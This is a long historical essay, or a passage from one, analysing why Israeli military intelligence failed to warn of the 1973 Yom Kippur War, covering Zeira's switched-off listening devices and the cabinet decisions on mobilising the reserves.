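AMAN held to its estimate even though many of its own people doubted it, and Bar-Joseph mainly blames Zeira and Bandman for this. In a preface added to *A Short Journey* in 2023, he wrote that the standard explanations from the study of surprise attacks, some of which he had used in 1998, were not good enough. Shalev and his two deputies had no research experience on Egypt, so the department treated Bandman as the authority on what Egypt intended. Zeira, who had already decided that war was unlikely, relied on Bandman for support. Bar-Joseph judged that both men were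 extreme in fitting the facts to their beliefs.

Psychologists call the trait he has in mind the need for cognitive closure, a wish for almost any definite answer over uncertainty. Arie Kruglanski, who developed the idea, distinguishes "seizing" on an early answer from "freezing" on it, after which later evidence makes little difference. In a 2003 article, he and Bar-Joseph applied the idea to Zeira and Bandman.

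It would explain why others in the same department could read the evidence so differently. It also fits the contrast with Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, who was more willing to hear conflicting views. In May 1967 AMAN under Yariv gave up its estimate that war was unlikely within weeks. Yariv's task was easier, though, because Egypt moved its troops into Sinai openly that spring.

AMAN made a similar mistake after Zeira and Bandman had gone. Bar-Joseph himself points out that it doubted Sadat's wish for peace until the eve of his visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, although Egypt had sent many signals and kept its agreements with Israel. He concludes that AMAN must make sure its analysts are equipped to judge such matters. But AMAN may also have been slow to give up a theory no matter who was in charge.

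Explanations from character are also partly circular, because much of the evidence that Zeira could not bear uncertainty is the pre-war behaviour that the trait is supposed to explain, though Danny Matt had remarked on his certainty much earlier. Even so, the personalities of two men can at most explain why AMAN's estimate did not change, not why the Chief of Staff and the cabinet relied on it.

### Groupthink and Oren's case against it

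Another common explanation is groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 for what happens when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to stay united. Yosef Zeira's story about the meeting sounds like an example.

Groupthink, however, usually means that people come to share the group's opinion or keep quiet about their doubts. Yaari, Ben-Porat and Yosef Zeira all spoke up, and their superiors overruled them. If Bar-Joseph's count is right, most of the senior analysts did not believe the estimate. It seems more accurate to say that the hierarchy silenced a majority than that the group persuaded itself of a wrong estimate.

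Groupthink fits Gedaliah better. He held back Siman-Tov's papers because he himself accepted the estimate, and nobody at headquarters had to order him to.

Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, objects to the charge for other reasons. He argues that everyone who plans has to make assumptions, and that this one came from secrets Marwan had passed to Israel, not from idle speculation. The assumption needed regular updating, and intelligence officers did argue about the relevant facts, especially whether the Soviet Union had sent Egypt Scud missiles that could reach Israeli cities. They decided that the missiles were probably not yet available to Egypt. Oren says this was a factual error and that the Scuds had been in Egypt since early summer.

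This defence of AMAN is weaker than it looks. One of the conception's conditions for war was that Egypt have surface-to-surface missiles, so if Oren is right about the Scuds, AMAN had reason to expect war even on its own theory. The error does show that the analysts were debating evidence, which people don't usually associate with groupthink.

Oren thinks there was a kind of groupthink in 1973, but about the army's strength. He writes that some 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders set aside AMAN's estimate and assumed that an attack was possible. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could stop any attack. He also blames Meir for seeing little urgency in offering Egypt territory.

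He has a good point about overconfidence in the regular forces, and Hod's assurances in April were an example of it. But the leaders had not entirely set the estimate aside. They treated war as possible on 5 October but ordered the big call-up only on the 6th, after Zamir sent a warning they believed. If they had simply trusted the regulars to hold, that warning would have made little difference to them.

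### A list of signs and no rule for using it

In October, AMAN did not use its own method for warning of war. According to Bar-Joseph, it had planned since at least 1960 to look for physical signs that an enemy was preparing to attack. Zeira's promise of a warning in the spring rested on the same idea. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* that Southern Command even had a guide listing 14 signs of an imminent attack, including the arrival of Egyptian special forces in the front line.

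Bar-Joseph argues that in October AMAN dropped this approach almost without noticing and judged the chance of war almost entirely by what it thought Egypt intended. Bandman told the Agranat Commission that his branch had looked at things from Cairo's point of view. This is sensible, but it is a poor reason to discount what lookouts on the canal can see, particularly if the analyst's understanding of Egyptian thinking is a year out of date.

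AMAN also changed its explanation without changing its conclusion. It first attributed the Egyptian build-up to the exercise. A day before the war, after signs had accumulated that did not fit an exercise, it decided that the Egyptians were afraid of an Israeli attack. Egypt may well have feared one, but AMAN had now given two different innocent explanations for the same build-up, and it had no rule about how much contrary evidence would make it reconsider the estimate.

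Some Israeli intelligence officers later blamed this on training. Analysts relied on experience and intuition, and generalised from what Egypt had done before, which made a change in its intentions hard to notice. Ben-Porat said that analysis, unlike signals intelligence, had no doctrine. Requiring analysts to compare rival explanations would probably have helped, because someone would have had to write down what an attack disguised as an exercise would look like. But Siman-Tov and Luntz reached the right answer without such a method.

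In *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War* (2010), Shalev considered which assessments an intelligence service can make with great certainty and which ones nobody should ask it to make. If a service cannot reliably judge an enemy's intentions, AMAN should have left paragraph 40 out. Ministers would then have had to look at the deployment and work out for themselves what it meant.

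### Egypt's deception

Egypt hid its preparations for the attack by holding an exercise on the canal, which gave it an ordinary reason to move troops, boats and ammunition to the front. It also told very few people about the attack. The IDF later questioned 281 captured Egyptian officers, and only 18 of them had known about it two days beforehand, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur*. This made the deception harder to detect, because most officers on the canal who talked about an exercise believed they were taking part in one.

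Shlaim describes several other measures in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*. The Arab governments welcomed peace initiatives by Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state. A story was planted in a Lebanese newspaper about Soviet equipment on the canal falling into disrepair. Syria dug in its tanks as if it expected to be attacked. Shlaim also counts the kidnapping of Soviet Jews by Palestinian gunmen in Austria as a decoy, though its connection with the war plan is less certain.

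He contrasts two theories of surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied Pearl Harbor, thought that important signals get lost among ambiguous and irrelevant ones. Barton Whaley, writing about Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, argued that a good deception makes the evidence *less* ambiguous by giving the victim a clear but false explanation. Tahrir 41 was this kind of explanation.

The exercise was an imperfect cover for Egypt's preparations. Siman-Tov suspected that it was a cover on the day it started. Ben-Porat noticed that the activity had spread beyond the exercise area, and the Mossad's source said outright that the exercise was a disguise. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, AMAN knew by mid-1973 that if Egypt attacked, two Egyptian armies would try to cross the canal and advance about ten kilometres into Sinai, and it knew many details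 of the Syrian plan. Egypt kept the date secret until very late, but the cover story was most convincing to people who already believed that Egypt was not ready to fight.

### How clear the signs were at the time

In hindsight, it is easy to pick out the reports that pointed to war. Shlaim thinks the Agranat Commission did this to some extent, and paid too little attention to the many signs at the time that pointed the other way.

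This can be partly checked. After the war Ben-Porat spent four years collecting about 1,500 pages of raw reports and AMAN publications from 1973. Nearly all the raw reports he chose were warnings, so his collection is open to Shlaim's objection. Bar-Joseph, who used it for *A Short Journey*, acknowledged the problem but thought there had been few reassuring reports to leave out, because hardly any source had positively said that war was not coming. AMAN cited no good report of that kind in its publications from the time, although one would have been the obvious support for its estimate.

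That is a reasonable argument, but sources can mislead an analyst without denying that a war is coming. Ammunition convoys and higher alerts can have innocent explanations, and analysts had recently seen Egypt gather an army without using it. Bandman said the build-up in May was one reason his branch had not taken the autumn build-up seriously.

The officers who disagreed are better evidence against Shlaim's objection, because they made their judgments before anyone knew the outcome. Siman-Tov wrote both his papers, and Yaari received his reprimand, several days before the attack. People with ordinary access to intelligence could therefore read the signs correctly at the time.

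Historians remember the officers who warned in October 1973 because war followed, and have had little reason to look for any who warned about earlier exercises and were wrong. If some of the same officers had raised the alarm every time Egypt practised crossing the canal, their superiors would have had a better reason to ignore them.

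## The listening devices that the director kept switched off

AMAN had listening devices inside Egypt, called the special means, that it could use to check whether its estimate was right or the officers who doubted it were. For most of the week before the war, Zeira kept the devices switched off. The Chief of Staff and the defence minister thought they were on and picking up nothing.

### What the devices were

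Most details of the devices are still secret. The usual description comes from the American journalist Howard Blum, quoted in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. He says the devices ran on batteries and tapped telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. Unit 848, AMAN's signals unit, could turn them on by signalling a hidden transmitter. Operators in Israel then heard the calls and any conversation in the rooms with the telephones and telex machines.

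Abraham Rabinovich writes in The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War* (2026) that a helicopter flew technicians and a commando escort into Egypt one night in the spring of 1973 to tap the lines of units that would take part in preparing a war. The project must have started earlier, because Ben-Porat, the unit's commander, was already relying on the special means when he promised Meir in the summer of 1972 that she could count on a timely warning.

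Uri Naaman, a young AMAN lieutenant who knew the material well, said there was "no gold there", but that the material let Israel see past Egyptian disinformation. In May 1973, while Israel was preparing for a possible war, the operators heard evidence that Egypt was only holding an exercise. Senior officers concluded that the devices could give at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack, which the army's plans assumed it would have. But both the devices and Zeira had so far been tested only on a false alarm.

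### Why only Zeira could switch them on

Using the devices was risky. Their batteries did not last long, and replacing them meant sending commandos back into Egypt. The Egyptians might also find the devices and remove them, or leave them in place and use them to feed Israel false information.

In the summer of 1973 Egypt found a piece of Israeli equipment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises an article by Bar-Joseph, reports that it was one of the special means, found by accident. Israel Hayom says it was other equipment with no direct link to them. Either way, from June AMAN ran the special means only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked, and Zeira alone had the authority to activate them.

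It was reasonable to have one senior person guard such a valuable source, but Zeira was also responsible for the estimate that the devices were supposed to check. He would have lost AMAN's best equipment if Egypt discovered the devices, whereas Elazar would have to fight without his reserves if no warning came.

Zeira knew what the devices were for. He told the Agranat Commission that he had asked himself, "where is my insurance in case the research people are wrong?" He answered that he had excellent sources he could use to check whether their theory still held.

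His rule for using them defeated this purpose. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, he testified that his criterion was "a situation of uncertainty". He had felt uncertain only twice: between 30 September and 1 October, after a particular piece of intelligence, and between 4 and 5 October, when he learned that Soviet advisers were leaving Egypt. In between, he "had no doubt" that he was watching an exercise. Because he would test the theory only after he began to doubt it, the devices would stay off if the analysts were wrong and he believed them, which was the situation he wanted insurance against.

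### The week before the war

Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed AMAN's collection department, told the commission that he had asked Zeira two or three times a day, from Sunday 30 September to Thursday 4 October, to activate the devices, and that Zeira had refused each time. The requests began during the first of the two periods when Zeira said he had been uncertain, so if Digli's dates are right, Zeira did not follow even his own rule.

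Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Digli thought the situation "was unusual" and that AMAN should make the most of its equipment, though he was not predicting war. He pointed to the Egyptian exercise and to Syria's deployment, the largest since 1967. Bar-Joseph writes that Ben-Porat and Aryeh Shalev also asked for the devices to be activated. Shalev's request is the most striking, because his own department had produced the estimate. Naaman recalled that when Digli made the case again two days before the war, Zeira shouted at him to "stop being a bunch of punks".

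Accounts differ on what happened next. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the technology unit in charge of the devices, says that on Thursday afternoon Zeira authorised only an overnight technical check and wanted the results at his house by six on Friday morning. Bar-Joseph adds that a malfunction kept one device running several hours longer.

Zeira told Israel Hayom forty years later that he had a document from the operator showing that the system ran from Thursday night until 11 on Friday morning and picked up nothing of value. He said a technical check took fifteen minutes. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees with him and says he saw a telegram, sent at two on Friday afternoon, in which the operator listed the lines he had listened to and the little he had heard. Kipnis also points out that routine checks did not need the director's order.

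According to Digli, Zeira approved full use of the devices only on Friday night, and they came on at midnight, 14 hours before the attack. Naaman says they then confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war, but Zeira testified that they gave no sign of it until the war had started.

Nobody in the dispute over Thursday night claims that the devices were running between Sunday and Thursday afternoon. A warning would have been most useful on those days, because Israel could still have called up its reserves in an orderly way.

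### What Elazar and Dayan believed

On the morning of Friday 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." The devices had been off for at least three hours by then if Langotsky is right, but if Zeira's document is right, they were still on and his answer was accurate.

Elazar's questions are a bigger problem for Zeira. After the war, Elazar told Ben-Porat that between 1 and 6 October he had twice asked whether AMAN was using all its sources, and that Zeira had said it was. Digli remembered Elazar telling him much the same. Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System* reports that Bar-Joseph places one such question four or five days before Yom Kippur. Zeira's document is no defence against this charge because it covers only Thursday night and Friday morning. But the evidence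 for the charge is second-hand: Ben-Porat and Digli, whose requests Zeira had refused, were recalling what they heard from Elazar, who was himself under attack for the failure.

The evidence of what Israel's leaders believed is better. Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Dayan told the commission that he had been certain they were on, and that this was a large part of why he thought Egypt could not plan a war without Israel knowing. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, had also been "completely certain" they were on. When a member of the commission told him they had been off, he said he was "shocked, not surprised."

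All three men had reason to present themselves as misinformed. But Zeira did not claim to have told them. He said he had a duty to report only to the Chief of Staff, and that he was not responsible for what the prime minister or defence minister knew. Yet he had not told the Chief of Staff either. When asked why, he said he did not usually "pass the buck" to his superiors. Yitzhak Nebenzahl, a member of the commission, retorted that this was "a matter of life and death".

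### Did Zeira deceive them?

Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira knew that his superiors believed the devices were working and chose not to correct them: "it was not a mistake. It was calculated." He admits, however, that historians will probably never fully explain Zeira's motive. The abstract of his 2013 article, *The "Special Means of Collection"*, uses the milder phrase "communication breakdown".

Zeira denied it. When the commission asked whether Dayan could have understood from his answer that the devices were on, he said that he had answered the question and "did not refer to" them. AMAN also intercepted Egyptian communications in other ways, so he may have meant that those sources were quiet. The commission also asked whether he should have made clear that the devices were off. His reply is still secret, except for a remark that "we would never discuss such particulars".

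A misunderstanding is easier to believe because Zeira and Elazar talked so little. Amos Gilboa, a former head of research at AMAN, wrote in 2015 that Zeira's predecessor, Yariv, used to drop in on the Chief of Staff every evening. Zeira did not continue these visits, and Gilboa found no sign that he and Elazar spoke privately in the week before the war. But Gilboa also describes Zeira holding back a report on the telegram that Unit 848 deciphered on Friday afternoon, in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow reported hearing that Egypt and Syria intended to go to war. Zeira said that he thought the source was unreliable, and Elazar did not see the report until 7:05 the next morning. In both cases Zeira decided what Elazar needed to know.

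The historian Adam Raz offers a different theory in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*. He agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled people about it, but doubts that Dayan was among those misled. Raz argues that Dayan wanted any war to begin with an Arab attack that the regular army would stop on a new defensive line, breaking the political deadlock. In Raz's account, Dayan therefore did not need to know exactly when the attack would come, and Zeira was serving Dayan's policy by keeping the information from Meir and Elazar.

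Dayan did have a strong interest in telling the commission that he had not known. But Raz largely infers what Dayan knew from what Dayan wanted. If Raz is right, Dayan's question on Friday morning was either an act for Elazar, who was in the room, or about something else. Dayan would also have been taking a huge risk on the Golan Heights, where the Syrians heavily outnumbered the Israelis.

The declassified testimony establishes that Zeira refused the requests, knew that the devices were off for most of the week and did not tell the people who were relying on the devices, but it does not establish that he meant to deceive them. He told the commission in November 1973 that AMAN's estimate was mistaken, although Rabinovich writes that he did not admit he had been wrong until an interview in 2025. Being wrong about the war is different from having misled anyone about the devices. Zeira died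 in November 2025.

### Would the devices have given a warning?

Kipnis doubts that the devices would have given warning of the attack. He says the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent out written orders in envelopes, at the last minute, to turn the exercise into an attack. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks the devices would have added nothing to what AMAN already had. Bar-Joseph does not claim to know what they would have picked up, but says the people who knew the project had practical reasons for trusting it. Ephraim Lapid, who was deputy head of the collection department, still did not know forty years later how valuable they were. Sefi Ben Yosef, a reservist who says he was the only person who worked on them, had not been called up that week and was diving in Eilat.

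Gilboa goes further and writes that the affair, though important, holds no special lesson for intelligence work. He finds the ambassador's telegram more instructive, because there AMAN had the right answer and failed to use it. He may be right if the question is what AMAN could have learned from the devices. But Elazar and Dayan also drew a conclusion from hearing nothing, and that conclusion would have misled them even if the devices were useless.

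### What silence is worth

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance of war. Working devices would detect preparations for a real war 90% of the time and give a false signal 5% of the time when no war was coming. The leader is told that the devices have picked up nothing.

If the devices are on, the chance of silence is 10% before a war and 95% otherwise. Silence then lowers the chance of war from 10% to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 1%. If the devices are off, they are silent whatever happens, and the chance of war stays at 10%.

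| The devices | Chance of silence if war is coming | Chance of silence if it is not | Chance of war after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 10% | 95% | about 1% |
| Off | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be on or off | 55% | 97.5% | about 6% |
| On, but able to detect only 20% of real preparations | 80% | 95% | about 9% |

A leader who would call up some reserves at a 5% risk of war should do so in every case but the first. If he wrongly assumes the first case, he won't call them up. The last row roughly matches what Kipnis and Shapira believe about the real devices. If they are right, silence should not have reassured anyone much, even with the devices running all week.

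An assessor who controls the test of his own theory can mislead people without lying if he doesn't run the test and they assume that he has. For example, the statement "We have heard nothing from the special means" is true when the devices are switched off.

Zeira may also have misled his superiors without intending to. His rule was to listen only when he was uncertain, so when the devices were silent, it was usually because he was confident. Elazar thought he had two separate reasons to expect peace, AMAN's analysis and the quiet on the Egyptian lines, but the quiet was mostly a result of the analysis. This mistake was also part of the background to the cabinet's decisions that week.

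Elazar could have avoided the mistake by asking how many hours the devices had run since Sunday, and on which lines. Giving him the authority to switch them on might not have changed whether they were used, since he might also have worried about losing them. But he would have known that they were off, and that their silence was not evidence against an imminent Egyptian attack.

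## What ministers were told between 25 September and 6 October 1973

In the eleven days before the war, Meir discussed the danger several times with small groups of ministers and officers. AMAN's assessment hardly changed during this time. Meir, Dayan and Elazar had doubts about it and took some precautions despite it, so it is hard to say how much the assessment delayed the call-up of the reserves.

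### King Hussein's warning

On 23 September King Hussein of Jordan asked for an urgent meeting with Meir. Jordan and Israel were formally at war, but the two leaders had been meeting in secret for years. On 25 September an Israeli helicopter brought Hussein to the Mossad's guesthouse north of Tel Aviv. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, he had recently attended a summit in Cairo where Sadat and Asad asked whether he would join an attack on Israel, and he had told them to leave him alone.

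Hussein told Meir that the two presidents would not put up with the existing situation much longer. His source in the Syrian army had reported that its units were in "pre-jump positions" for an attack. Meir asked whether Egypt would join Syria in a war, and he answered, "I think they will cooperate." Her question mattered because AMAN dismissed the Syrian build-up on the grounds that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

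People have disputed what Hussein said since Israeli newspapers reported the meeting in 1993. In those first accounts, he explicitly warned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Zeira said the same year that Meir had received a warning of war from "a very senior Arab personality", a claim that moved some of the blame from AMAN to her. Hussein, who did not want other Arabs to think him a traitor, maintained that he knew nothing of the war until it started.

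Meron Medzini, Meir's spokesman at the time, gives a version between these two in the Middle East Institute New Delhi's *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir*. He writes that the king was not sure how to interpret the report from Syria but said Israel had to take it as a fact. Hussein gave no date, and he could hardly have known one. Marwan later told the Mossad that on 25 September, the same day as Hussein's warning, Sadat had settled on 6 October and had kept the date to himself.

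So Hussein probably gave a serious warning that war was coming on two fronts, but did not say when. AMAN had some reason to be cautious about the warning. As Oren points out, the Jordanians' Syrian source knew the army's plans and deployments but not what Asad had decided, and an army can be ready to attack without having been ordered to do so.

Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran AMAN's Jordan desk, was listening from a back room. He told Shalev that the "bottom line" was a coming war with Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an alarmist. Keniezer also passed the gist to the head of the Syrian branch, who did not normally see information from the king. The branch head was presumably Aviezer Yaari, and Keniezer's message may be why Yaari warned Northern Command a few days later, for which he was reprimanded.

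Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight, during a break in the meeting. Dayan said he knew about the danger on the Golan Heights and would send reinforcements in the morning. The next day Zeira and Shalev told him that the king's warning was vague and probably guesswork, and Dayan agreed that war was unlikely. He still visited the Golan and ordered tanks from the 7th Armoured Brigade to join the one brigade there. The rest of the 7th followed on 5 October, and Brookings credits the brigade with saving the Golan in the first days of the war.

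Hussein's warning therefore did some good, although AMAN rejected it. But Dayan had prepared for trouble with Syria, not for a war on both fronts, and he did not call up reservists. On 30 September the CIA passed on a fuller report from the king that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack, and the Israelis told the CIA not to worry.

### The consultation of 3 October

Meir spent the next few days in Strasbourg and Vienna and returned on 2 October. The following day she held a consultation at her residence in Jerusalem. Shalev spoke for AMAN because Zeira was ill, and nobody invited Zamir.

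Shalev told Meir that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria feared another Israeli attack after losing aircraft in September. He reminded her that AMAN had been right in May, and he again called the risk of war low. But aerial photographs of the Golan showed a far larger Syrian deployment than in May. Syria now had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 about six months earlier, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two in May.

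Zamir could have added that in early September Marwan had reported Sadat telling King Faisal of Saudi Arabia that he would go to war "soon, very soon". AMAN's job was to weigh such reports, but ministers might have weighed this one differently if they had heard it from Zamir, who ran Marwan. Zamir might not have pressed the point, though. He had doubted Zeira's reasoning in December 1972, but he later admitted that Israelis, himself included, "simply did not feel them capable of war".

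Meir also had doubts, and Shai lists several questions she put to AMAN in the discussions before the war. She asked why the Arabs should be afraid of the IDF, and AMAN answered that they were always apprehensive. She asked whether Egypt might keep Israel busy while Syria did something on the Golan, which was close to the actual plan. AMAN replied that Asad knew his limitations. Both answers were further opinions from AMAN about what Arab leaders were thinking, with no facts that she could check.

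Golda Meir's best question was "How will we know when we know?" Before 1967 the Egyptian army had to cross some 300 kilometres of Sinai to reach Israel, and the IDF could mobilise while it was on the way. Now the Egyptians were already at the canal, so their movements would give much less warning of an attack, and the Israeli reserves were about 400 kilometres away. AMAN told her that it would have several days' warning because it would notice the Egyptians clearing their positions along the canal. Shai points out that clearing these positions was a sign of a new war of attrition, not an all-out attack.

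He thinks the answer should have alarmed a government with so many former generals in it. Elazar could have responded by planning how the standing army would hold out for a day or more if no warning came, but he did not, and none of the ministers insisted on it.

Meir had been asking worried questions, but at the end of the meeting she shook Shalev's hand and thanked him for calming her. She scheduled the full cabinet meeting on the danger for Sunday 7 October, the day after Yom Kippur. Her thanks and her willingness to wait until after the holiday are good evidence that AMAN's reassurance affected her.

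### The Soviet evacuation and the meetings of 5 October

On the night of 4 October, after Sadat and Asad had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was coming, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Sadat was bitter about the airlift, which he took as a sign that Moscow had no confidence in his army. It was also a serious breach of secrecy, since a military exercise by an ally would not normally lead a government to evacuate families.

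Zeira reported on the airlift to the General Staff on the morning of 5 October. Ynetnews' *How Israel’s generals were taken by ‘complete surprise’ in 1973* quotes the minutes. He described the Syrian state of emergency, the 300 extra guns along the canal and the tanks the Egyptians had moved towards the water. He said 11 Soviet transport planes had arrived in Egypt and "it is not clear why". Most Soviet ships had left Alexandria, which he called very rare.

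Zeira offered three explanations for the Soviet behaviour. The Soviets might fear an Israeli attack, they might fear an Arab one, or they might have quarrelled with Egypt and Syria. He did not say how likely each was. A quarrel with both countries on the same night would have been an unlikely coincidence, and Israel's leaders knew they were not planning an attack, although the Soviets did not know this. The second explanation, fear of an Arab attack, was correct, but Zeira concluded that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low". He then added that there were "more question marks than 24 hours ago".

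Elazar agreed that war was unlikely, but he pointed out that the Egyptian deployment would serve for attack as well as defence, and asked whether the enemy could attack at short notice. "We have no positive proof that they are not ready to attack," he said. He was asking whether the new evidence was strong enough to let the army relax. This was a better approach than AMAN's, which was to ask whether the evidence was strong enough to overturn Zeira's theory.

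He put the regular army on its highest alert and discussed how to call up reservists during the fast, when Israeli radio was off the air. He suggested telephoning people and having them tell their neighbours to switch on Army Radio. But he did not start the call-up. He told the generals that if Egypt and Syria meant to attack together, "we will still be forewarned".

Meir then held consultations at her bureau in Tel Aviv. Because the fast was about to begin, only ministers in or near the city were called. Zeira repeated that the probability of war was low. But according to the Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), the participants, including Zeira, were now less sure and thought war might break out, perhaps even on Yom Kippur. They decided that the regular forces could deal with an attack until the reserves arrived.

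That evening Meir's office cabled the Israeli embassy in Washington with two possible reasons for the tension: either Egypt and Syria feared Israel, or at least one of them planned to start a war. The office did not say which was more likely. It asked Kissinger to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel would not attack, and to warn them that Israel would hit back hard if they attacked. According to a note in the margin, Israel would want military equipment at once if there turned out to be a "reasonable possibility" of an Arab attack.

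By Friday evening Meir's office was treating war as one of two real possibilities, although the official estimate was still that war was improbable. The government had raised the alert, sent more tanks north and asked for American help, but it had not called up the reserves. Several ministers did not know there was anything to discuss.

### Zamir's telegram

At about half past two that morning, Israeli time, Marwan had contacted the Mossad in London and used the code word for war. Zamir took a morning flight to meet him. The inquiry after the war criticised Zamir for going back to sleep for a couple of hours before he left. Zamir complained in 2013 that Meir's military secretary had kept a message of his from her for ten hours, Gross reports in *‘Odds of war lower than low’*. This was probably the news of Marwan's alarm, because the secretary passed on the result of the meeting within minutes.

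Zamir saw Marwan late on the evening of 5 October and telephoned Israel at about 3.40 the next morning. Ten minutes later the secretary woke Meir and told her that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. "I knew that this would happen," she said, and asked what they should do now. The full report reached her bureau a few hours later. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* includes a translation of it.

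Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind with his "finger on the button". He said the Egyptians would cross the canal on five or six bridges, advance about ten kilometres and try to hold that ground under the protection of their anti-aircraft missiles. The Syrians would attack the Golan at the same time. He also reported two movements that Israel could check. Egyptian warships had already sailed for Tobruk in Libya, and Egypt's airline had sent planes from London and Munich to Libya without their passengers.

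Marwan had supplied documents on which AMAN based the conception. He now told Zamir that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not operational and that Egypt would attack without using them, which meant it would fight even though the conception's condition for war had not been met. When Zamir asked about the logic of starting a war now, Marwan answered that it made no sense. An analyst who trusted Marwan's old documents had good reason to trust this warning too.

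He also suggested trying to stop the war by having Israeli radio and newspapers publish the plan. The Egyptians would then see that they had lost surprise and might call off the attack. Zamir recommended considering publication, without mention of Sadat's own movements. The government did not publish the plan. Meir instead told the Egyptians privately, through the Americans, that Israel knew about the attack, but this had no effect.

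### The arguments of 6 October

Dayan heard the news shortly before six in the morning. He told the army to call up some reservists and evacuate the children from the Israeli settlements on the Golan, but not to order a general mobilisation on the basis of the news. At five past eight he, Elazar and Zeira met Meir and two senior ministers, Yigal Allon and Israel Galili.

Zeira had already told the army that war would begin that evening, but in this meeting he still doubted it. Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War* quotes him saying that the Egyptians and Syrians were prepared but "know they will lose". He thought that Sadat did not have to fight, had not yet given the order and might back down. Marwan had also said that Sadat might change his mind, but put the chance at 1%.

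Elazar wanted to strike first. He said Israel's air force could destroy Syria's at noon and then the Syrian missiles, so that Israeli pilots could operate freely against the Syrian army when it attacked in the late afternoon. He said this would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives". Dayan would not allow a strike "even five minutes beforehand", because the world would call Israel the aggressor. Meir found the idea tempting but said this was not 1967 and nobody would believe Israel. She put off a decision, though in practice she had already decided. At 10.15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, "although it would make the situation much easier for us".

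Meir sided with Elazar on mobilisation. Dayan was willing to add to his smaller call-up during the night if necessary, but Elazar argued that the world would react in much the same way to mobilising 70,000 men as to mobilising 200,000. Meir said that if war came, Israel had to be in the best possible position, and Dayan gave way.

Meir approved the large call-up at about nine in the morning. She had learned of the coming attack at ten to four, and it began at about two in the afternoon, so half the warning time had already passed. AMAN's estimate had little to do with that delay. Dayan accepted that war was probably coming but still held out for a smaller mobilisation because of how a large one would look abroad.

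The full government met at noon. Several ministers were astonished, because nobody had told them anything in the days before. When the sirens went off, they were arguing about what to do about Syria if only Egypt opened fire. "I am angry that they surprised us," Meir said, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. At six o'clock she told the nation in a broadcast that Israel had not been surprised. There was some truth in both statements, since by that morning she knew that war was coming, but she had expected it later in the day and with far more soldiers at the front.

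### Did AMAN's estimate keep the reserves at home?

The order of events is the best argument that the intelligence assessment influenced the decision to mobilise. According to the Israel State Archives, Marwan's warning moved the government's view of war from "low probability" to near certainty. The call-up followed within hours, although the political and economic costs of mobilising had not changed overnight.

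Zamir's message raised the leaders' estimate of the chance of war from "low" to 99%, so their response to it cannot show what they would have done if AMAN had told them 30%. The message also gave the time of the attack, so on Saturday they could no longer put off the decision in the hope of learning more, as they could on Friday.

Oren holds that the leaders saw the warning signs for themselves and overrode the estimate, and he thinks the estimate mattered much less than Israelis believe. He argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that they waited because acting seemed to have greater drawbacks than doing nothing, especially with an election three weeks away, and because they thought the worst case would not be very bad. If he is right, they would have done the same even if the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry had raised the probability of war to "medium" or "high".

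The minutes of 5 October support part of this. Elazar raised the alert despite the estimate, and Meir's office treated an Arab attack as possible. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes Elazar as managing a risk instead of simply accepting a forecast. It finds that he and Dayan misjudged how well the regular army would cope on its own, a judgment for which AMAN was not responsible.

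But Oren goes too far in saying that the leaders discarded the estimate. On Friday Elazar told his generals that he did not believe war would happen, and that he expected a warning if it did. Both beliefs came largely from AMAN. Taking precautions against war does not mean rejecting the view that war is unlikely. Oren's claim about the election is also hard to test. Medzini agrees that the politicians wanted no distraction from a campaign built on the slogan "You never had it so good". But politicians rarely say in a meeting that they are thinking of the election, so the lack of any mention of it in the published minutes proves little.

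AMAN and the politicians also influenced each other. Brookings describes a small circle of people who shared the same assumptions and kept confirming them to one another. Dayan later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt" for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies, so he easily accepted an estimate that they would not dare to attack. If AMAN had warned of war in September, Dayan might have argued with it. The estimate therefore reinforced assumptions that the politicians already shared with AMAN.

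The minutes support Zeira's claim that AMAN reported the enemy's capabilities accurately. His briefing on 5 October contained nearly everything a listener needed to be worried. But he then interpreted the evidence for the generals, in stronger language than AMAN's written review used later that day. He could have stopped after reporting those capabilities and said that he did not know what Egypt and Syria intended. When Meir asked questions that called for facts, AMAN answered with its view of what Egypt and Syria were thinking. Since AMAN volunteered its judgment of their intentions whenever it briefed the government, it can't disown that judgment afterwards.

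### The argument that policy failed

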